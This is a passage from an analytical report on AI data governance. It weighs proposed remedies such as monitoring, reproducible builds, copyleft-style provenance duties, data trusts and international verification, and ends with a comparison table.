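Hatta also recommends monitoring in real time how a system collects, uses and shares data. Anthropic's screening of its agents suggests that software can do this at scale. The main benefit for data governance is that a company can learn sooner what data it has, which it must know before it can notify anyone. But monitoring also creates a new store of sensitive information. Ansari notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

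Hatta also wants rules that change with the technology, to address the fear that AGI will outpace its regulators. Governments already do some of this by leaving details to an agency. For instance, the European Commission wrote the template for training-data summaries and can revise it without amending the AI Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty under which a technical body would keep a list of permitted AI methods and could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

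An agency still works at human speed. A law could instead contain duties that take effect automatically, such as a stricter audit once models had chosen more than half of a system's training data. Developers would then have to publish that share, which they don't now report. Hatta suggests that AI systems might take part in governance themselves. That would be faster, but it's unclear who would check them, particularly if the regulator's model and the developer's model have the same faults.

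Hatta's last recommendation is to involve ethicists, social scientists and people from more parts of the world. This might change which rules people choose, though it wouldn't make any rule easier to enforce. For example, the forty kidney patients might care most about who can identify them, while engineers and lawyers may see them as a small gap in a dataset.

### Reproducible builds and copyleft

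Hatta also raises the possibility of requiring "reproducible builds". In software, this means that anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program, and can confirm that the version a company distributes contains nothing extra. For AI, the developer would publish its data, code and settings so that anyone could retrain the model. The public could then check the model's training, much as a verifier can with a proof of training data.

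The comparison with software is imperfect because, as Choi and colleagues point out, small variations in hardware keep a model's parameters from matching exactly even when its training is repeated faithfully. A checker therefore has to accept a near match, and could miss a small undeclared addition to the training data. Few organisations could afford to repeat a leading model's training. If a system kept learning from the web and its users, repeating its training would also require a stored copy of everything it had encountered, in order.

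Hatta also suggests that complete open-source transparency may become essential for AGI. That would conflict with privacy, because the hospitals' developer couldn't publish the patient files, and without them nobody could reproduce the research system's work. It would also conflict with withholding hazardous data, because publishing a full dataset would give everyone access to any dangerous material in it.

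Most of the conflict disappears if different people have access to different information. A developer could publish its code and the hash of every training item, and let verifiers examine the data on a secure computer. A photographer could then compute the hash of her picture and look for it among the published hashes. This would find only exact copies, since resizing the picture would change the hash.

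Hatta also borrows copyleft from free software. Copyleft is weak as a licence term for machine-made data that has no copyright, but Hatta proposes that governments mandate something similar, in procurement and beyond. A law could require anyone who trains on a model's output to pass on its provenance record and the conditions attached to it. Under such a law, the hospitals' restrictions would have stayed with the synthetic cases when the developer traded them to the Canadian university. This would do much to restore the assumption that developers can record where data came from. It would fail whenever somebody copied the text without the record or moved it to a country without the rule. A strict form of copyleft, which forced everyone down the chain to publish their data, would bring back the conflict with privacy.

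### Data commons and trusts

Technical checks can establish only whether a developer kept its promises. Data commons and data trusts are ways for contributors to decide together what those promises should be. In a commons, a community manages a shared collection under rules that its members agree on. In a trust, trustees control access to the data and must act in the contributors' interests. Hatta summarises a study in which the Open Source Initiative and Open Future favour moving from simply publishing data to managing it as a commons. They also call for stronger intermediaries and a fair division of the value that shared data creates.

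Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how community control of data can work. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from its community in ten days, used the recordings to build speech-recognition tools, and kept control over who else could have them. It succeeded partly because the recordings were scarce and its contributors cared about them. People who have posted on many websites have no such organisation, and developers have already copied much of what they wrote.

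A trust's rules determine who decides how its data is used. A hospital trust might let trustees approve routine research but require a patient vote before any commercial licence. Under the GDPR, patients would keep their individual rights, including the right to withdraw consent, so the trustees couldn't fully bind them. The trust would restore the assumptions that people choose the data and state its purpose, at least for the data it controls. It would also give patients someone to hold responsible for releasing the data.

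Paying patients is less promising. If a developer paid $10 million for the records of 2 million patients, an equal split would give each of them $5. A trust could do more by spending the money on a kidney clinic or on enforcing the licence. Paying people according to their data's influence on the model would favour the forty patients with the rare disease, but that influence can't be measured reliably enough to set anyone's share.

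The bargaining power of data trusts depends on developers needing their data. If models can learn mostly from their own attempts and from synthetic examples, a threat to withhold human data will be weaker. But a model can't discover how patients respond to a new drug unless someone measures it, even if it can write more examples of a known disease. Real data also helps prevent model collapse. Trusts therefore seem likely to keep some influence over new observations and lose it over ordinary text.

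Timing also matters, because once a developer has turned the hospitals' records into synthetic cases, it may never need the originals again. The patients' interest in privacy remains just as strong after their data loses its market value, and a trust set up only to sell data would be poorly placed to defend it.

### International agreements

The remedies so far bind only developers within some government's reach. The most prominent recent proposal for going further is the UK's "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common safeguards, and will seek that agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

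EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Two of these could affect data governance, though none is a rule about data. A duty to report incidents might have covered the Medicare breach, and an independent checker could ask for a proof of training data. Both depend on wording that governments have yet to negotiate. The G20's existing statement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), opens with productivity, growth and the workforce.

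Some international law already covers data. The Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection convention is open to countries outside Europe, and its 2024 treaty on AI requires members to protect personal data but largely lets them decide how. Both treaties protect privacy, but neither was designed to establish what data a rival state had used to train a model.

Researchers who work on that problem mostly start with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, covers only agreements that governments would enforce through hardware. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this may not be enough, because AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. A lasting halt would have to address all three, since advances in one could offset limits on another.

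Baker and colleagues want states to be able to establish which data a rival used, as well as which models and code. A verifier would have to confirm both that declarations about the use of AI chips are true and that there are no undeclared uses. Proof of training data helps only with the first task. For the second, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The device could also expose undeclared data collection, because an agent's downloads would pass through the same connection.

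Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably evade these until engineers had done much more work on them. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. All six target the use of thousands of chips for months. They might catch a state that secretly trained a model on stolen medical records, but not someone running a copy of Kimi K3 on two servers to collect more such records.

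### Remedies against the six assumptions

The table compares the remedies as if they worked as their proposers intend. It leaves out adaptive rules and wider participation because they affect how people make rules and don't repair any particular assumption. No remedy in the table fully restores the developer's ability to correct or delete data after training. Machine unlearning attempts this directly, but it mostly hides what a model knows.

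| Remedy | Data is a set the developer can describe | People choose the data | Purpose stated in advance | Data can be corrected or deleted later | Source can be recorded | Someone answers for the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Yes, if the dataset is complete before training | No | No | Partly: can confirm that a retrained model left a record out | Partly: shows which file, not its origin | No |
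| Run-time permissions and logs | Partly | Replaced: people choose the limits | Yes, task by task | Partly: helps to find notes and outputs | Yes, for logged channels | Partly: names who approved the limits |
| Built-in constraints | No | Replaced: the system applies people's rules | No | No | No | No |
| Continuous monitoring | No | Partly: people can intervene | No | No | Partly | Partly: the company finds out sooner |
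| Reproducible builds | Yes, if the developer can publish everything | No | No | Partly, by retraining | Partly | No |
| Copyleft-style duties | No | No | Partly: conditions travel with the data | No | Yes, while the record stays attached | Partly |
| Data commons and trusts | Yes, for data they control | Yes, for data they control | Yes, in the licence | Partly: for future models | Yes, up to the point of release | Partly: trustees answer for release |
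| International agreements | Partly, if they include checks on data | No | No | No | Partly | Partly: governments answer to each other |
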